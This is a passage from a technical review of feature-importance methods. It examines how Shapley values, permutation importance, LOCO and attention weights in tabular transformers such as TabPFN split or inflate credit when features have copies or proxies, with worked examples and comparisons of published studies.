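credit for R = ½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)]).

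If the model outputs Z, its expected output given the noisy proxy Q = q is ρq, so Q gets a credit of ρq/2 and Z gets the rest of the prediction. With ρ = 0.9 and a row where Z and Q are both 2, Q gets 0.9 and Z gets 1.1. Noise can give the proxy a negative share of a positive prediction. If Z = 0.5 and Q = −0.2, Q gets −0.09 and Z gets 0.59.

The formula can give a nonlinear proxy substantial credit even when its correlation with the true signal is zero, as it is for Z and Z². If the model takes Z as input and outputs its square, the column Z² determines the prediction completely and gets half the credit, whereas it gets none if the model outputs Z itself. A proxy's share depends on how well it predicts the model's output, which may not be a linear function of anything in the table.

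The sign of a feature's credit can change between datasets even if the model and the row stay the same. Suppose a model outputs Z, and Q has a correlation of 0.6 with Z in one dataset and −0.6 in another. For a row with Q = 1, the conditional credit for Q is +0.3 in the first dataset and −0.3 in the second. Both values are correct, since Q = 1 accompanies a high prediction in one population and a low one in the other. But an analyst who reads the sign as the direction of the model's response to Q would be wrong both times, because the model's output does not depend on Q.

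An exact copy's credit cannot change sign on its own, because it always equals the credit of the feature it copies. Mohseni and colleagues prove that the reversal is possible for imperfect proxies, but they do not show an example in malware data. Their measurements of dependence between groups of features show only that the conditions for proxy credit are common.

### Interactions

Splitting becomes more complicated when the model multiplies features instead of adding them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider the outcome Y = ZW + noise, with the noisy proxy Q as a third column, and measure importance by explained variance. No feature explains any variance alone, because ZW averages zero given any one of them, and Z and Q together explain none either. Z and W together explain all of the explainable variance, which is 1. W and Q together explain ρ², because the best prediction from them is ρQW.

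The Shapley shares follow from what each feature adds in the six possible orders.

| Order | Z adds | W adds | Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 1 − ρ² | 0 | ρ² |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 1 − ρ² | ρ² | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 − ρ²/3 | 1/2 + ρ²/6 | ρ²/6 |

At ρ = 0.9, Z gets 0.23, W gets 0.635 and Q gets 0.135. Without Q, Z and W would get 0.5 each. Half of the 0.27 that Z loses goes to its proxy, Q. The other half goes to W, because Q makes it more likely that a usable partner is already present when W is added. W's score therefore depends on whether Z has proxies, unlike in the additive example.

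The 1/m rule also fails because of the interaction. Suppose the table contains m identical versions of Z, counting Z itself. W completes the product whenever at least one of them comes before it, which happens in m/(m + 1) of the orders. W therefore gets m/(m + 1), and each version of Z gets 1/(m(m + 1)). With one copy added, Z falls from 1/2 to 1/6, rather than to the 1/4 that the 1/m rule would give. With eight copies added, W gets 90% of the importance and Z gets about 1%, although the outcome depends on Z and W in the same way.

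Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the corresponding formula for a single prediction. With two features A and B, the credit for A is the average of what A adds alone and what it adds after B. If the table also contains a copy of B, the weights on these two terms change from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3. The credits of B and its copy generally don't add up to B's old credit, so summing over the copies doesn't always undo the splitting.

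### Duplicated features in malware detectors

Mohseni and colleagues looked for credit splitting in detectors of malicious Windows programs. They trained the detectors with the boosting libraries LightGBM and XGBoost on EMBER-2018, a public dataset that describes program files by properties such as byte frequencies, readable strings and file headers. Both detectors had an AUC of 0.990, so a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. They then added exact duplicates of features and compared the attributions before and after.

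For LightGBM and 20 duplicated features, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, which is almost exactly the 50% that the theorem predicts for m = 2. The duplicates received 2.262. As the number of injected duplicates rose to 100, the loss for LightGBM settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. The loss for XGBoost varied much more, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. In some groups of features the originals lost more than 80% of their attribution, while in others they briefly gained some. Predictive performance did not change.

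Mohseni and colleagues present this as a confirmation of the theorem, with the detectors "held fixed" so that only the explanation changes. But their explanations of the results make sense only if they refitted the detectors on the widened table, in which case training could have produced the division of credit. They attribute the LightGBM plateau to additional copies entering few or no splits, and the XGBoost results to tie-breaking among duplicates. A detector trained before the duplicates existed would have no splits on them and no ties to break.

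The attribution algorithm also matters, and the paper doesn't state which one the experiment used. The usual choice for boosted trees is TreeSHAP, which estimates conditional expectations from the number of training rows that reach each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that TreeSHAP cannot credit a feature that appears in no tree, because the trees contain no information about its distribution. So if the experiment had really used the old detectors, TreeSHAP would have given every duplicate zero credit.

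The numbers are also more consistent with refitting than with conditional values. Exact conditional values would be identical for an original and its duplicate, but the duplicates received about 10% more credit in total. Conditional values also don't depend on how a library breaks ties, so they don't explain why XGBoost is erratic. And if copies of the same feature are added, the theorem predicts that the original's loss of credit will keep growing, to 75% with three copies and 90% with nine, rather than levelling off below 50%.

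The figure of 0.495 is weak evidence that the conditional formula caused the loss, because random tie-breaking during training would also move about half of the reliance to the duplicates. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, which has a short proof. A cleaner experiment would keep the original detector, add the duplicates to its input without using them in its computation, and estimate conditional Shapley values for the expanded input. Any credit for the duplicates would then come from the attribution method.

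The same study measures how far real malware features are from independent. In EMBER-2018 and a second dataset, BODMAS, the byte frequencies, strings and byte-entropy features form a correlated cluster. In EMBER-2024, the strongest pattern is synergy, in which two groups of features predict the label better together than their separate contributions suggest, with the largest interactions at about 0.20 bits. Mohseni and colleagues infer that redundancy harms conditional attributions and synergy harms interventional ones. The claim about synergy doesn't follow, because interventional attributions have problems when features depend on each other, whether or not they interact. In the ZW example, Z and W are useful only together, but they are independent, so replacing one with a random draw never creates an impossible row.

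### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which version is correct. Critics targeted SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attributions. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined the conditional version in 2017 but estimated it by treating features as independent, which gives the interventional version.

Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut is the right definition. They distinguish a property of a person, such as income, from the number in the income field of the model's input. The number in the field causes the output, whatever causes the person's income. To measure its effect, one sets that field to a value and leaves the other fields with their usual joint distribution. The average output is then the interventional v(S). The calculation needs no causal knowledge beyond the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.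 On this view, giving C any credit in the model Z + W is a mistake, and better estimates of the conditional distribution would make SHAP worse.

They also compare the two versions numerically, on linear models of simulated data and of smartphone sensor data. The interventional values come closer to the reference, which is each coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. But Chen and colleagues show that this reference is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment confirms that the software estimates that value well, not that it is the value people should want.

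The main objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table with X₁, X₂ and the engineered column X₃ = X₁X₂. Hiding X₃ means replacing it with a random value that almost certainly isn't the product of the other two. No such row appeared in training, so the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary, but that prediction still affects the explanation.

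With C = Z³, this problem can be made arbitrarily large. The model Z + W + (C − Z³) makes the same predictions as Z + W on all real data, because C − Z³ is always zero there. For the row with Z = 2, C = 8 and W = 1, its interventional credits are −6, 8 and 1. These numbers correctly describe the function, but a user who sees only real rows would learn little from them. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who deliberately built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

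Defenders of the conditional version see credit for unused features as useful. A lender might remove a protected characteristic from its model but keep a postcode that predicts it. Interventional values for the missing characteristic are zero by construction, while conditional values can reveal the indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues make this point about bias, but add that a simple correlation analysis could also find the proxy. According to Olsen and colleagues, Covert and colleagues (2021) make a more formal argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

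The drawback is that a feature's Shapley value depends on which other columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same function. One includes a sensitive feature, and the other also includes a harmless-looking feature perfectly correlated with it. The sensitive feature's measured influence differs between the audits, and if the model is additive, it is half as large in the second. Somebody who wanted to hide the feature's influence could add more copies.

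Chen and colleagues, who defend interventional and conditional Shapley values for different purposes, also found in their gene-expression experiment that credit can be spread by changing how the model is trained instead of how its output is attributed. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, interventional values recovered more of the true genes than they had for the lasso. Computing conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. But an elastic net shares weight only as far as a linear model can use each column, so it would not split credit evenly between a gene and its cube.

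Much of the disagreement goes away once someone specifies the question. Interventional values suit an engineer who wants to know which input fields a program reads. An even split between Z and C is correct for a laboratory that wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome.

Neither version perfectly answers a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Nobody can change Z without changing Z³. For the model ∛C + W, the interventional version gives Z no credit, although changing Z would change C and therefore the decision. The conditional version gives Z some credit, but it would do the same for a column that merely correlates with C and has no effect on it. Answering the applicant requires knowing which columns change when others are changed. *cc-Shapley* (2026) and several earlier proposals build this causal knowledge into the calculation.

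No consensus has emerged. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends both versions over causal ones because they are more practical, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) still describes researchers as divided. In practice, the choice often depends on how much computation each version needs. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) suggests that this is probably why most software uses the interventional version.

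### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Computing interventional values requires only the model and a sample of rows, while computing conditional values also requires the distribution of the hidden features given each set of known features. With M features there are 2^M sets, which is 128 for seven features and 16,384 for fourteen. A table with 261 columns, the median in the TabReD collection, has more than 10^78. Sampling the sets can reduce the number of distributions to estimate, but each sampled set still requires its own estimate.

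The obvious approach is to average predictions over training rows that match the known values, but continuous features almost never match exactly. One can use similar rows instead, but these also become scarce when many features are known. Olsen and colleagues note that loosening the similarity criterion further breaks the dependence between features. If every row counts as similar, the method becomes the interventional one again.

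Another approach assumes a convenient form for the joint distribution, such as a multivariate normal. This works badly for nonlinear proxies. Suppose the model is Z + W and the software treats Z and C = Z³ as jointly normal. It then estimates E[Z | C] with the best straight line, C/5, but the true value is ∛C. The table shows the resulting credits for Z and C when the software uses the exact means and covariances.

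| Z | C | Exact credit for Z, C | Credit under the normal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.3, 2.7 |

The copy gets too little credit for ordinary rows and too much for extreme ones. A Gaussian copula, which first converts the ranks in each column to normal scores, would fix this because Z and Z³ have the same ranks. It would not help if the model used Z² instead, because Z and Z² would still be uncorrelated after the conversion. Z would then get no credit even though it determines the prediction.

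A third approach estimates the conditional expectation by regression, without modelling the distribution. For each set S, it trains a regression to predict the original model's output from the features in S. This works because the conditional expectation is the best prediction under squared error. In the comparison by Olsen and colleagues, methods that assume a distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. For unknown distributions, they recommend either flexible generative models or regressions similar in form to the model being explained.

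Training thousands of regressions is slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) instead use TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. This transformer was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and predicts on a new table from labelled rows given as context, without further training. For each set S, the researchers give it only the columns in S and the predictions to be explained.

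The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so each method's score is the average squared difference between the actual predictions and the estimated v(S). Even perfect estimates would have a positive score, because hidden features affect the prediction. On seven measurements of abalones with an average absolute correlation of 0.89, the independence shortcut scored 8.679 and TabPFN 1.135. On such a table, the shortcut therefore estimates something very different from conditional Shapley values. TabPFN had the best scores on three of the five datasets. With all eight abalone features, it took about 4 minutes on a GPU, while the previous best method took 12 hours on a CPU.

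TabPFN did less well when the model to be explained was built from trees, whose predictions change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse than tree-based regression there. That description fits the Adult dataset, where TabPFN scored about 0.029 against 0.026 and took three days instead of 35. On the Wine dataset, however, its best score was 0.129, which is closer to the independence shortcut's 0.145 than to the 0.071 of separate random forests.

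## What permuting or removing a feature shows when copies exist

Shapley values take a lot of computation because they average over many sets of features. Permutation importance and LOCO change one feature at a time. Permutation importance shuffles a column and keeps the model, while LOCO deletes the column and fits a new model. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a column only among rows with similar values of the other features. For one model of the running example, Z scores 200 under ordinary permutation importance and zero under both LOCO and conditional permutation importance.

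### Shuffling one copy at a time

Permutation importance has three steps:

1. Measure the fitted model's error on rows it was not trained on.
2. Shuffle one feature's values across those rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the error again. The score is the increase.

An additive model sums a separate function fⱼ of each feature. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that if such a model is the best possible predictor, the score of Xⱼ under squared error is 2Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)). Shuffling replaces Xⱼ with an independent draw X′ⱼ, so the prediction changes by fⱼ(X′ⱼ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ). The model's original error is uncorrelated with this change, so the score is the average squared change. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, which gives the factor of 2.

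Suppose the table contains m copies of Z, counting Z itself, and the model recovers Z from each copy and averages the results. Each copy then contributes Z/m, which has variance 1/m², so it scores 2/m², and the scores of all m copies sum to 2/m. With ten copies, each scores 0.02 and the whole group scores 0.2, while W still scores 2. The Shapley values of copies in an additive model also shrink, but their sum stays the same. Permutation scores shrink faster because shuffling one of ten copies changes the prediction by a tenth as much, and the score depends on the square of that change, so it falls to a hundredth.

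Gregorutti and colleagues also cover imperfect copies. If m features each have variance 1, correlation c with one another and covariance τ with the outcome, each feature's permutation importance is 2(τ/(1 − c + mc))². With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this importance falls from 0.44 for two features to 0.001 for 62. Importances from random forests of 1,000 trees, averaged over 100 simulations, followed this curve closely.

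The shrinkage can reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each correlated feature an importance of 0.27 and each independent feature 0.72. If one of the correlated features is deleted and the model is refitted, the other rises to 0.98 and ranks first. An analyst who deletes several low-ranked features at once could lose both correlated features.

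Shuffling the copies together solves the problem if the analyst knows which columns to group. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, apply the same random permutation to every column in a group, so each Z stays paired with its own Z³. The group's score is twice the variance of its total contribution, so it equals 2 for any number of copies of Z. The researchers also suggest dividing the score by the number of features to compare groups of different sizes, but for m copies that would reduce the score to 2/m again.

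### Large weights that cancel

Permutation importance can also be far too high. The model 10Z − 9∛C + W makes the same predictions as Z + W on every real row, because ∛C equals Z. But shuffling Z alone changes the prediction by ten times the change in Z and raises the error by 2 × 10² = 200. In general, if the weights on Z and ∛C are b and 1 − b, their permutation scores are 2b² and 2(1 − b)².

| Model | Shuffle Z | Shuffle C | Shuffle both together |
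|---|---|---|---|
| Z + W | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (Z + ∛C)/2 + W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10Z − 9∛C + W | 200 | 162 | 2 |

W scores 2 for all three models. Ignoring every feature and always predicting the average would raise the error by only 2, so scores of 200 and 162 can't measure predictive value.

Near-copies can produce such weights by chance, though ridge regression makes this much less likely. Suppose the second column is Z plus a measurement error with standard deviation 0.01, and least squares fits a model to 100 rows with a noise variance of 1. The weight on the second column has a standard error of about 10, so a weight of −9 would be unremarkable. A model with weights of 10 and −9 still predicts well, with a squared error only 0.008 above the minimum, but its permutation scores are again 200 and 162.

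Large opposing weights aren't always an accident. Gregorutti and colleagues note that permutation scores also rise when two useful features are negatively correlated. With τ = 0.2 and c = −0.9, their formula gives each feature a score of 8, although the outcome's variance is only 1. The model needs both features here, because together they explain 80% of the variance and either one alone explains 4%. A reader can't tell this case from the accidental one by the scores alone.

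### Rows that could not occur

The scores of 200 and 162 come entirely from impossible rows, such as one with Z = −1 and C = 8. Interventional Shapley values rely on such rows too. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

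The formulas so far assume that the model stays additive on such rows, which is true of linear models but not necessarily of flexible ones. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In linear models, all five ranked about equally in importance. In random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

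To find the cause, they tried a simpler outcome that depended on x₁ but not on x₂, again with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. Few or no training rows combine a high x₁ with a low x₂. In that region, each tree predicts an average of rows from one end of the data or the other, depending on how it split. The forest's predictions there therefore vary with x₂, so shuffling x₂ raises the error even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks also inflate the scores, but they do so because networks trained on different samples make very different predictions in the empty regions.

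More data removed the inflation when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the inflation shrank but had not disappeared at 5,000 rows. I don't expect more data to solve the problem for a deterministic proxy, because every training row lies on the curve C = Z³, and a shuffled row leaves it unless it happens to get its own value back.

A tree with four groups shows how arbitrary the scores can be. Suppose the tree predicts Z and splits first at Z = 0, then at C = 1 on the positive side and at C = −1 on the negative side. For a row with Z = 2 and C = 8, it predicts 1.53, the average of Z above 1. If shuffling changes Z to −2, the row moves to the negative side, where its high C puts it in the group with Z between −1 and 0. The prediction becomes −0.46, an average over training rows that resemble neither Z = −2 nor C = 8. With unlimited data, the score in this tree is 0.91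 for Z and 0.43 for C. A tree with the roles of Z and C exchanged would make the same predictions on real rows, but the two scores would swap.

### Deleting a feature and refitting

LOCO avoids impossible rows because both of its models make predictions only for real ones:

1. Fit a model with all features and measure its error on unseen rows.
2. Delete one feature, fit again with the same method, and measure the new error.
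3. Subtract the first error from the second.

With enough data and a flexible method, the result approaches conditional importance. Under squared error, this equals E[Var(f(X) | X_rest)], the average variance that remains in the best possible prediction, f(X), when only the other features, X_rest, are known.

Z and C therefore both score zero, as would each of ten copies. But deleting all the copies together raises the error by 1, as much as deleting W. One copy is enough to bring the deletion score to zero, whereas permutation scores fall gradually as copies are added. The deletion score reaches zero only if the method can make full use of the copy. Linear regression cannot fully replace Z with Z³, so deleting Z would still raise its error.

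Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call this dependence on other features "correlation bias". They propose a modified score, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the rest. With exact copies, however, the data don't determine this score. It is half the permutation score of the true prediction function, and all three models in the table above fit the data equally well, so the modified score for Z could be 1, 0.25 or 100. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that the importance of a perfectly correlated feature is better described as "not identified" than as zero.

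An importance of zero is still the right answer for someone deciding which measurement to stop paying for. If a clinic buys two tests that always agree, it can cancel either one without losing information, however strongly the current model relies on it. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes a company that has an established screening test and wants to add one of two new tests. The company should compare how much each new test adds to the established one. If it could use only one test in total, it should instead compare how well each test performs alone.

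The defence holds for only one deletion at a time. Once the clinic has cancelled one test, the other becomes indispensable, so the clinic must recompute the scores before cancelling anything else. The defence also doesn't apply to every use of the scores. In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) distinguish finding a small, accurate set of features from ranking all influential features for experts to study. Two strongly correlated features may represent different physical quantities, and an expert would want to see both.

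Refitting takes a lot of compute, since a table with 261 columns requires 262 models. With tabular foundation models, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid refitting by removing the column from both the labelled context rows and the rows to be predicted. For random forests, Bénard and colleagues developed the Sobol-MDA, which removes a feature's splits from the existing trees and recomputes the predictions from the training rows. This method relies on splits the forest has already made, so if every tree used Z and none used C, removing the splits on Z would lose the signal, although a refitted forest could recover it from C.

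Hooker and Mentch use another variant, which shuffles the column and then retrains the model, so that the number of columns stays the same. They applied it to a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining, which suggests that the other columns could largely replace it.

### Shuffling only among similar rows

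Conditional permutation importance keeps the fitted model but replaces a feature's value with one that could plausibly occur alongside the row's other values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) motivate it with hospital data in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Hospitals with more surgical complications have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients with similarly severe illness. A score conditioned on severity would therefore give the complication rate little or no importance.

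Their algorithm uses the forest's own splits to decide which rows are similar:

1. Choose the features to condition on, such as those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
2. For each tree, collect all the thresholds at which it splits those features, and use them to divide the rows into cells.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell and measure the loss of accuracy on rows that the tree was not trained on.
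4. Average the losses over all trees.

If the conditioning were exact, every copy would score zero. When C = 8, Z can only be 2, so resampling Z returns 2 and the prediction stays the same. This holds even for the model 10Z − 9∛C + W.

Under squared error, the exact conditional permutation score is twice the LOCO score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives a short proof for the best possible predictor. With the other features held fixed, the original and resampled predictions are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice its variance. A model refitted without the feature predicts the mean of that distribution, so its error rises by only that variance. For Z and its noisy proxy Q with ρ = 0.9, the variance of Z given Q is 0.19, so LOCO gives 0.19 and conditional permutation gives 0.38. This relationship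 need not hold for other measures of error or for a poorly fitted model.

Bénard and colleagues show that the usual permutation score for random forests converges to a sum of three terms. The first is the LOCO value, and the second is the variance the feature would contribute if it were independent of the others. The third grows with the dependence between features and, in their view, has no clear interpretation. For Z in the model Z + W, with Q also in the table, the terms are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. They add up to 2, the same score Z would get without Q, so the total doesn't show that Q could replace most of Z.

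In practice, the conditioning is only approximate. Strobl and colleagues simulated four features with correlations of 0.9, two of which had a coefficient of 5, and compared those two with independent features that had coefficients of −5. Ordinary permutation gave the correlated features much higher scores, while conditional permutation scored both kinds almost equally. They regard this as an improvement because the coefficients are equal in size. But exact conditional permutation of the true function would give each of the two correlated features about 6.6 and each independent one 50. The cells were probably too coarse to remove most of the dependence, which would put the result between ordinary and exact conditional permutation. Debeer and Strobl later made the strictness of the conditioning an explicit setting.

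The four-group tree shows how much coarse cells matter for copies. Its thresholds on C are −1 and 1, so permuting within the middle cell can still move Z anywhere between −1 and 1. The conditional score of Z is therefore 0.29 instead of zero. The only threshold on Z is 0, and C's conditional score is 0.49, slightly higher than its ordinary score. A deeper tree would have finer cells and smaller errors. Choosing the conditioning features by linear correlation causes a separate problem, because it would overlook Z² when resampling Z.

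Another approach predicts the feature from the other columns and shuffles only the prediction errors. If a straight line predicts Z from C, the errors have a variance of 0.4, and Z scores 0.8 instead of zero in the model Z + W. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that shuffled errors can also push values outside the range of the data. They first convert each column's ranks to normal scores, then convert the results back. Like the Gaussian copula for Shapley values, this would work for Z³ but not for Z², where it would shuffle Z freely and create impossible rows again.

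### Checking a suspected proxy

In the running example, the added column's own LOCO score is zero whether the column is an exact copy of Z, a noisy proxy for it or pure noise, so an analyst can't use that score to check whether the column is a proxy. The table gives the rise in error after refitting without Z, without the added column, and without both.

| Added column | Remove Z | Remove added column | Remove both |
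|---|---|---|---|
| Z³ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q with ρ = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| ZW | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If removing two columns together hurts the model's performance more than the two separate removals combined, that is evidence of redundancy. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of features and then retraining to be the most reliable check they know of. But a table with 261 columns has 33,930 pairs, and testing pairs is not always enough. If the table contains Z and two copies of it, removing any two of the three doesn't hurt performance.

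Permutation importance tests whether a particular fitted model uses a column. Shuffling a column that the model ignores cannot change any prediction, so a nonzero score shows that the model uses the column, at least on the shuffled rows. The size of the score is much less informative, since it may reflect dilution, cancelling weights or predictions for impossible rows. A score of zero doesn't show that the column lacks information. For example, C scores zero in the model Z + W, although it could replace Z completely.

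None of these scores identifies the feature that generates the outcome. Du and colleagues consider an outcome that depends on both U and U², with a column for each. LOCO gives U² zero because U determines it, even though U² enters the equation. If the outcome depends on U² alone, both columns score zero. For Z and Z³, a sufficiently flexible method gives the same LOCO results if the two columns are swapped, so refitting cannot show which one is the copy.

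## Attention as a measure of importance in tabular transformers

Permutation importance needs new predictions for every feature, and LOCO usually needs a new model. A tabular transformer calculates attention weights whenever it makes a prediction, so an analyst can read them without extra predictions or a new model. These weights control how much information the transformer takes from each column. But they always add up to one, so a copy of Z can reduce the attention on both Z and W.

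### From attention weights to importance scores

The tabular foundation model TabPFN represents every cell of a table, including the outcome, by a vector called a token. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how version 2 updates these tokens in 12 layers. Each layer contains attention between rows, which moves information among the cells of one column, and attention between features, which moves information among the cells of one row. Importance scores come from the attention between features. In each row, the outcome's token collects information from the features as follows:

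1. The outcome's token supplies a query vector q. Each feature j supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ.
2. The score of feature j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ).
4. The outcome's token receives the weighted sum Σ aⱼvⱼ.

In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) use the weights aⱼ as importance scores. They extended TabPFN to tables with more than 30,000 columns, such as tables of gene activity, because permutation methods are slow on tables this wide. A feature's score is the attention it receives from the outcome's token, averaged over all rows, layers and heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). They acknowledge that attention varies substantially across all three, but argue that a feature the model attends to in many of them is probably important.

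The score requires one token per feature. By default, TabPFN combines several columns in one token, adds derived columns and sometimes drops columns, so Kolberg and colleagues switched these steps off. If Z and Z³ shared a token, attention could not distinguish them. The score is harder to apply to TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model, because it compresses each row into a single vector before its 12 main layers, so those layers contain no attention to individual features.

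### How copies change attention shares

Suppose a table has 512 columns. Two informative features score 5, and 510 noise columns score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, the informative features together receive 296.8/(296.8 + 510), or 37% of the attention. If eight noise columns are replaced with copies of the informative features, which also score 5, the two original features receive 296.8/(1,484 + 502), or 15%, while all ten signal-carrying columns together receive 75%. The original features' share falls by more than half, although the total attention on the signal doubles.

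This differs from how other scores split credit. In an additive model, the Shapley values of a group of copies keep the same sum, and their permutation scores usually add up to less than before. Attention to the group grows, because each copy adds another e⁵ to the group's total. If the informative features are Z and W, and all eight copies are of Z, each of the ten columns gets 7.5%. Z and W still tie, as they do under marginal importance. But an analyst who adds up the copies will find 67% for Z's group and 7.5% for W, although the two signals matter equally.

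The example assumes that copies and originals get equal scores. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so small differences in score have large effects. If the copies score 3 instead of 5, the two original features receive 31% of the attention.

Whether a real model scores copies equally depends on its design. TabPFN attaches a random identifier to each column, so even identical columns have different tokens. Mitra, another model in the study by Biloš and colleagues, has no such identifiers, so two identical columns must receive identical attention. Mitra also converts values to quantiles before processing them, and Z and Z³ have the same ranks, so it should divide attention equally between them.

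### Nonlinear proxies in TabPFN

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) measured how TabPFN's attention changes as nonlinear proxies replace noise columns. Their synthetic tables had 1,500 training rows, 512 columns and two classes. Two columns were informative, between 1 and 128 were proxies, and the rest were random noise. Each proxy was the square, sine or exponential of one informative feature, or the product of both, randomly scaled and shifted. They used version 2 of TabPFN with one token per feature.

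According to Hu and Ghelichi, the rescaling makes every proxy different and prevents a trivial mapping back to the informative features. But standardizing the columns would undo the rescaling. The four transformations of two features produce only seven distinct columns, three for each feature and one product, so most of the 128 proxies are rescaled duplicates of others. The proxies also differ greatly in how much they reveal about the original features. An exponential preserves all the information in a feature, except where the researchers clipped values beyond ±3, whereas a square loses the sign.

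Attention changed, but accuracy did not. The researchers measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a random case from one class higher than a random case from the other. The next table gives the attention ratio in the last layer, which is the average attention to an informative feature divided by the average attention to all other columns. The first three rows come from three ways of generating the data, and the last comes from the softmax example, with equally scored copies as the proxies.

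| Number of proxies | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 81 | 64 | 19 | 6 | 0.997 throughout |
| Two clusters per class | 73 | 56 | 33 | 21 | 0.984–0.986 |
| Classes closer together | 151 | 52 | 13 | 11 | 0.873–0.876 |
| Softmax example | 94 | 45 | 14 | 4 | – |

With 510 other columns, a ratio of R means that the two informative features receive R/(R + 255) of the attention to features. Their share fell from 24% to 2.4% in the first row, from 22% to 8% in the second and from 37% to 4% in the third. The lost attention went to proxies rather than noise. When Hu and Ghelichi filled all 510 other columns with noise, the ratio was between 126 and 168, or shares of 33% to 40%.

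The ratios also limit how much attention an average proxy could have received. Even if the noise columns received none, the 128 proxies with a ratio of 6 would each receive on average 64% as much as an informative feature. For the ratios of 21 and 11, the limits are 19% and 36%. TabPFN therefore gave the average proxy less attention than an informative feature. It may have distinguished the original features from their proxies, or it may have ignored the less useful transformations. The results can't show which, because they don't separate the exponentials from the squares.

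Hu and Ghelichi also ranked the columns by attention. The informative features always took the top two places when the only other columns were noise. When proxies were present, an informative feature sometimes dropped out of the top two, although the informative features' average rank often worsened only slightly.

Finally, the researchers compared the attention pattern with three reference patterns, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. One reference pattern spreads attention evenly over all columns. Another divides it evenly between the informative features, with a weight of one millionth for every other column. The remaining one divides it evenly among informative features and proxies. Applied to the softmax example, the measures give these values:

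| Reference pattern | No copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all 512 columns | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Even over the two informative features | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Even over informative features and copies | 4.1 | 1.4 |

With many proxies, TabPFN's attention was also closest to the pattern that includes them. Hu and Ghelichi treat the divergence from an even spread as a sign that attention remains structured. The divergence rules out an even spread, but it can't detect credit splitting. In the example, it rises from 1.4 to 2.4 while the informative features lose more than half their share.

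They also computed SHAP values for a case with eight proxies. One informative feature still ranked first, but the other fell out of the top two, and the proxies had higher values than the noise columns. Conditional Shapley values would produce this result by splitting credit, even if the model read only the informative features, whereas interventional values would produce it only if the model relied on the proxies. In both cases, an analyst who kept only the two highest-ranked columns would lose an informative feature and could not tell this from the model's accuracy.

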